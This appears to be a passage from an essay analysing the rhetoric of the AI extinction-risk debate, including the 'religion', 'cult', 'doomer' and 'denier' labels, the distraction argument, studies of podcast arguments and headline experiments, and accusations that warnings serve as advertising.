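The survey can't show that dismissals caused the experts' ignorance, because it did not measure whether any of them had heard the subject called a religion and then avoided it. An expert might also know an idea under another name or have thought of it independently. Someone who has never heard the term "instrumental convergence" may still understand that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off.

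An experiment would be more informative. Researchers could teach the main arguments to a randomly chosen half of a group of experts, then ask everyone how worried they were. If the taught half were more worried than the rest, ignorance would explain some of the lack of concern. If they understood the arguments but were no more worried, safety researchers would find it harder to blame their critics' views on not having read enough.

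### How people argue about extinction

The religion charge is easy to find in headlines but may be less common when people have time to explain themselves. For *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) collected 463 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, an American series of interviews that usually last two or three hours. The episodes date from 2018 to April 2025, and their guests included Yudkowsky, Yampolskiy, LeCun, Amodei and Andreessen.

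Language models did most of the coding. Two models separately summarised what each guest said about AI, and a third compared and combined the summaries. The models then broke each argument into a conclusion and its premises, including unstated ones. They sorted the premises into five types: present facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions, and moral judgements. Finally, they paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones and looked for the first premise on which the two speakers disagreed.

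LeCun and Yampolskiy are one such pair. LeCun said designers can control how an AI behaves, and Yampolskiy said controlling a superintelligence is impossible. The models identified this as the root of their disagreement, and the rest of what the two men said about safety largely followed from it.

Truong and colleagues revised the paper in September 2026 and added more arguments. The table shows where disagreements about extinction began in an earlier version and in the revision.

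| Root of the disagreement | Earlier version | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 37% | 40% |
| Forecast | 27% | 26% |
| Present facts | 19% | 19% |
| Definition | 17% | 4% |
| Moral judgement | 1% | 11% |

In both versions, about two-thirds of the disagreements began with a forecast or a claim about cause and effect, so the debate looks less like a clash between faiths than the insults suggest. The speakers mostly agreed that human extinction would be bad and disagreed about whether AI would cause it. But the shares for definitions and moral judgements differed greatly between the versions, so these smaller figures depend heavily on how the researchers selected and coded the arguments.

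The revision also lists each causal argument about extinction with the number of speakers who made it. One speaker compared the belief in AI doom to a religion and complained that believers make up a mechanism when asked how the disaster would happen. Six pessimistic speakers complained of complacency, saying that people deny the danger because it is unsettling or because no catastrophe has happened yet.

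Optimists and pessimists were about equally likely to explain their opponents' views without addressing whether those views were justified, and neither side did so often. Four of the 101 optimistic arguments (4%) did this. They were the religion charge, two arguments that fear of AI comes from science fiction and culture, and one that it comes from the status anxiety of clever men who don't want a machine to outsmart them. On the pessimistic side, the complaint of complacency accounts for 6 of 115 arguments (5%). Counting only the religion charge on the optimistic side might suggest that pessimists do this much more often.

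Interviews with one host are a limited sample. About 88% of the guests who discussed AI risk were men, and more than 60% were academics or technology executives. Guests are also likely to be more polite to an interviewer than to strangers on social media, and a search for reasoned arguments would miss a passing insult. The number of speakers also doesn't measure influence, since one famous guest can popularize a phrase by using it once.

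### The distraction argument

The *Nature* editorial called for serious discussion of "actual risks" in place of fearmongering about existential ones. Many critics also worry that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI causes now, such as discrimination and surveillance. Unlike the religion charge, this objection doesn't depend on whether superhuman AI is coming, because even a true warning could draw attention away from something more urgent.

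Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument from articles and interviews. Its main premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI, gives technology companies a more prominent role in the debate, and lets them frame the dangers in ways that suit them. The argument adds that if such talk does this, it distracts people from addressing present harms.

Swoboda and colleagues ask of each effect whether it happened, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it led to distraction. Investment in AI rose as warnings became more common, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both. They also point out that companies express strong concern about immediate harms that could damage their brands, and they cite agreements through which OpenAI restricted what people could say about harms of every kind. That policy would be odd for a company trying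 to shift attention from one kind of harm to another.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the effect on individuals in three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants. They registered their plans in advance so that they couldn't choose the analysis after seeing the results. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read headlines about its immediate effects on society or about its benefits. All of them then rated how concerned they were about various dangers.

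Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Participants were much more concerned about present harms than about extinction, whichever headlines they had read. These results are good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry to divide among risks. They are weaker evidence about the effects of years of news coverage, because participants saw a few headlines and answered soon afterwards.

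*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. A parliamentary committee with limited time has to choose between two concerns, even if a voter can worry about both. The paper also cites research by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make well-documented harms less visible.

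The evidence about institutions is mixed. Research on AI ethics grew alongside safety research. Silva and Oduro counted 318 ethics papers in 2020, about 4.6% of all papers, and 1,213 in 2025, about 6%. Ethics research might have grown even faster without competition from safety research, but the counts show no sign that safety research displaced it.

The developers' safety frameworks are better evidence for the critics. Most set thresholds for dangers such as biological weapons, hacking and loss of control, but not for discrimination. Silva and Oduro found two exceptions, NVIDIA and Cohere. If a model systematically disadvantages Black applicants for housing, most frameworks don't require the developer to act. The developer may have other policies on discrimination, and laws may apply, but its most prominent safety promises don't cover it.

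Some people who warn about extinction have also openly ranked it above other harms. Asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance, Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, replied that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". That is true, but it would justify neglecting present harms only if work on them took resources needed to prevent extinction, and if those resources would have prevented it.

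*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply to the *Nature* editorial, asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. The question is a fair response to the editorial, but it does not help a committee decide how to divide its time between the two.

### "Cult" and "doomer" in politics

The labels became more political in 2023, when governments began to consider regulating AI. That June, Andreessen wrote in *Why AI Will Save the World* that AI risk had "developed into a cult". He compared its supporters to the coalition behind Prohibition, the US ban on alcohol, which included Baptists who sincerely believed that drinking was destroying society and bootleggers who wanted the ban because they profited from illegal sales. He thought that AI also had sincere believers, and that its bootleggers were people whose salaries or grants depended on alarm and executives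 who wanted regulation to protect them from competitors.

Andreessen's comparison helps identify who gains from a law, but it can't show whether the law is needed. Bootleggers profited from Prohibition whether or not the Baptists were right about alcohol. Andreessen also has a stake, since his firm invests in AI companies that regulation could slow down.

Senior American officials were using similar language by 2025. In February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". In August, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", partly because no company had gained a large lead over the others. In October, he accused Anthropic of using fear to shape regulation in its favour.

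Sacks's August claim is more useful than an insult because he said what the other side got wrong. The people who predicted that one company would take a sudden and decisive lead should lower their confidence if it doesn't happen. But "doomer" also covers people who made no such prediction. Truong and colleagues use the word for anyone whose conclusion is pessimistic. Seven of the speakers on that side of the extinction debate were worried about governments or companies using AI to control populations, and a politician who refutes the forecast of a sudden lead hasn't addressed that concern.

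Nobody can tell from these speeches whether the labels changed any policy. The American government had other reasons to oppose regulation, including competition with China and the hope of economic growth. It might have made the same decisions without the word "doomer", and its officials may have adopted the word because it suited a policy they already preferred.

Seth Baum, an American researcher on catastrophic risk, had considered this possibility in *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018). Yampolskiy borrows his distinction between intellectual scepticism, which aims at the truth, and politicised scepticism, which has some other purpose. Tobacco companies practised the second kind when they spread doubt about whether smoking causes cancer. Baum thought most scepticism about superintelligence was honest at the time, but that AI companies could one day have strong financial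 reasons to promote it.

Baum also suggested that people may reject the evidence that machines will outperform them because such machines could threaten their sense of self-worth. The podcast guest who blamed status anxiety used almost the same motive to explain why clever men believe in the danger, so the motive can't help us decide who is right.

### Prophecy as advertising

Baum expected companies to deny the danger for profit, but many critics now accuse them of exaggerating it for the same reason. On this view, a company that warns of a superhuman machine is telling investors that it knows how to build one. The company risks little by giving the warning, because the disaster is always in the future, and it can meanwhile present itself as the responsible choice.

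OpenAI's handling of its language model GPT-2 made people suspicious early on. In February 2019 the company announced the model but held back the full version, saying that people might misuse it to produce deceptive text at scale. Newspapers around the world described the model as too dangerous to release. OpenAI released the full version nine months later, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. Some researchers concluded that the caution had been a publicity stunt. But a company that was sincerely cautious and turned out to be wrong would have acted the same way and received the same publicity.

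The advertising charge and the tobacco comparison predict opposite behaviour, but companies could plausibly have a motive for either, since they gain both from suggesting that their products are powerful and from denying that regulation is needed. A company might therefore stress remote and impressive dangers while playing down the ordinary ones that could lead to lawsuits. Researchers could test this by comparing what companies tell investors, regulators and customers about the same risk. If a company mentioned extinction mainly when it was raising money, the advertising charge would be much stronger.

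Even proof of a cynical motive behind the warnings would be weak evidence about whether the danger is real, since Turing and Wiener warned of it before there was an AI industry to advertise. Yudkowsky wants the companies to stop, so he is very unlikely to be deliberately helping them sell anything.

### What dismissal has done well

Scientists can't investigate every strange idea, and most ideas that sound like science fiction are wrong. Filtering out ideas by their bad reputation is crude, but it saves time and money. Rejecting a true claim does little harm when the claim is trivial, but it can do great harm when the claim concerns a disaster. That is a reason to spend a little time and money checking dangerous possibilities, as the AAAI panel did, before dismissing them.

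Sceptics have also pushed believers to say what they mean. Chalmers set out his argument in numbered premises so that opponents could see exactly what they had to deny and what they would have to accept as a result. Thorstad then attacked particular premises, and Goertzel spelled out the Singularity Institute's argument before he answered it. The podcast guest who called AI doom a religion also fairly asked for a mechanism. Believers can answer by describing one and saying what evidence would count against it.

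The useful part of each of these criticisms is the specific objection, because researchers can work on it. If a critic says they have not explained how the system would get out of its sandbox, they can try to explain it. Accusing them of being in a cult gives them nothing to work on and may even be counterproductive, since people who feel insulted tend to listen more to those who already agree with them.

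### "Deniers" and "sceptics"

People who worry about AI also have labels for those who disagree with them. Yampolskiy calls someone an AI risk denier if they reject all concern, including concern about systems already in use. He reserves "skeptic" for people who doubt the danger from future superintelligence, and concedes that the evidence for that danger is weaker because nobody can yet test such a system. He describes the skeptics as very smart, ethical people who are making a great mistake.

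The word "denier" gets its force from its use in climate science and history. Climate scientists have measured rising temperatures for more than a century, and anyone who denies the warming has to explain away those measurements. Yampolskiy defines denial as unwarranted doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus on AI risk. But he finds that consensus mainly in the AI safety community, many of whose members joined because they were already worried.

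Yampolskiy's 2021 survey of scepticism lists about 35 objections in six groups and is a convenient guide to what critics have said. In 2023 Vemir Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy published a longer survey that sorts the objections "by the type of mistaken thinking involved". This classifies every objection as a mistake before the reader has seen any of them. Two of the headings call objections an "illusion".

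The later survey is also inconsistent about motives. Its introduction says it will reveal, at least implicitly, what motivates the critics, but it later says that nobody can judge in good faith whether a given sceptic has a hidden agenda. The second position is better because AI companies and safety researchers both have a financial interest in the answer.

Sorting critics in this way often dismisses them, as calling believers a cult does, by explaining why they hold a view without addressing whether they are right. For example, the 2021 list has a group called "biased objections" that includes the claim that most AI researchers are not worried. Field's 78% suggests that this is false, but it is a factual claim, and a survey can refute it without anyone deciding whether the person who made it was biased.
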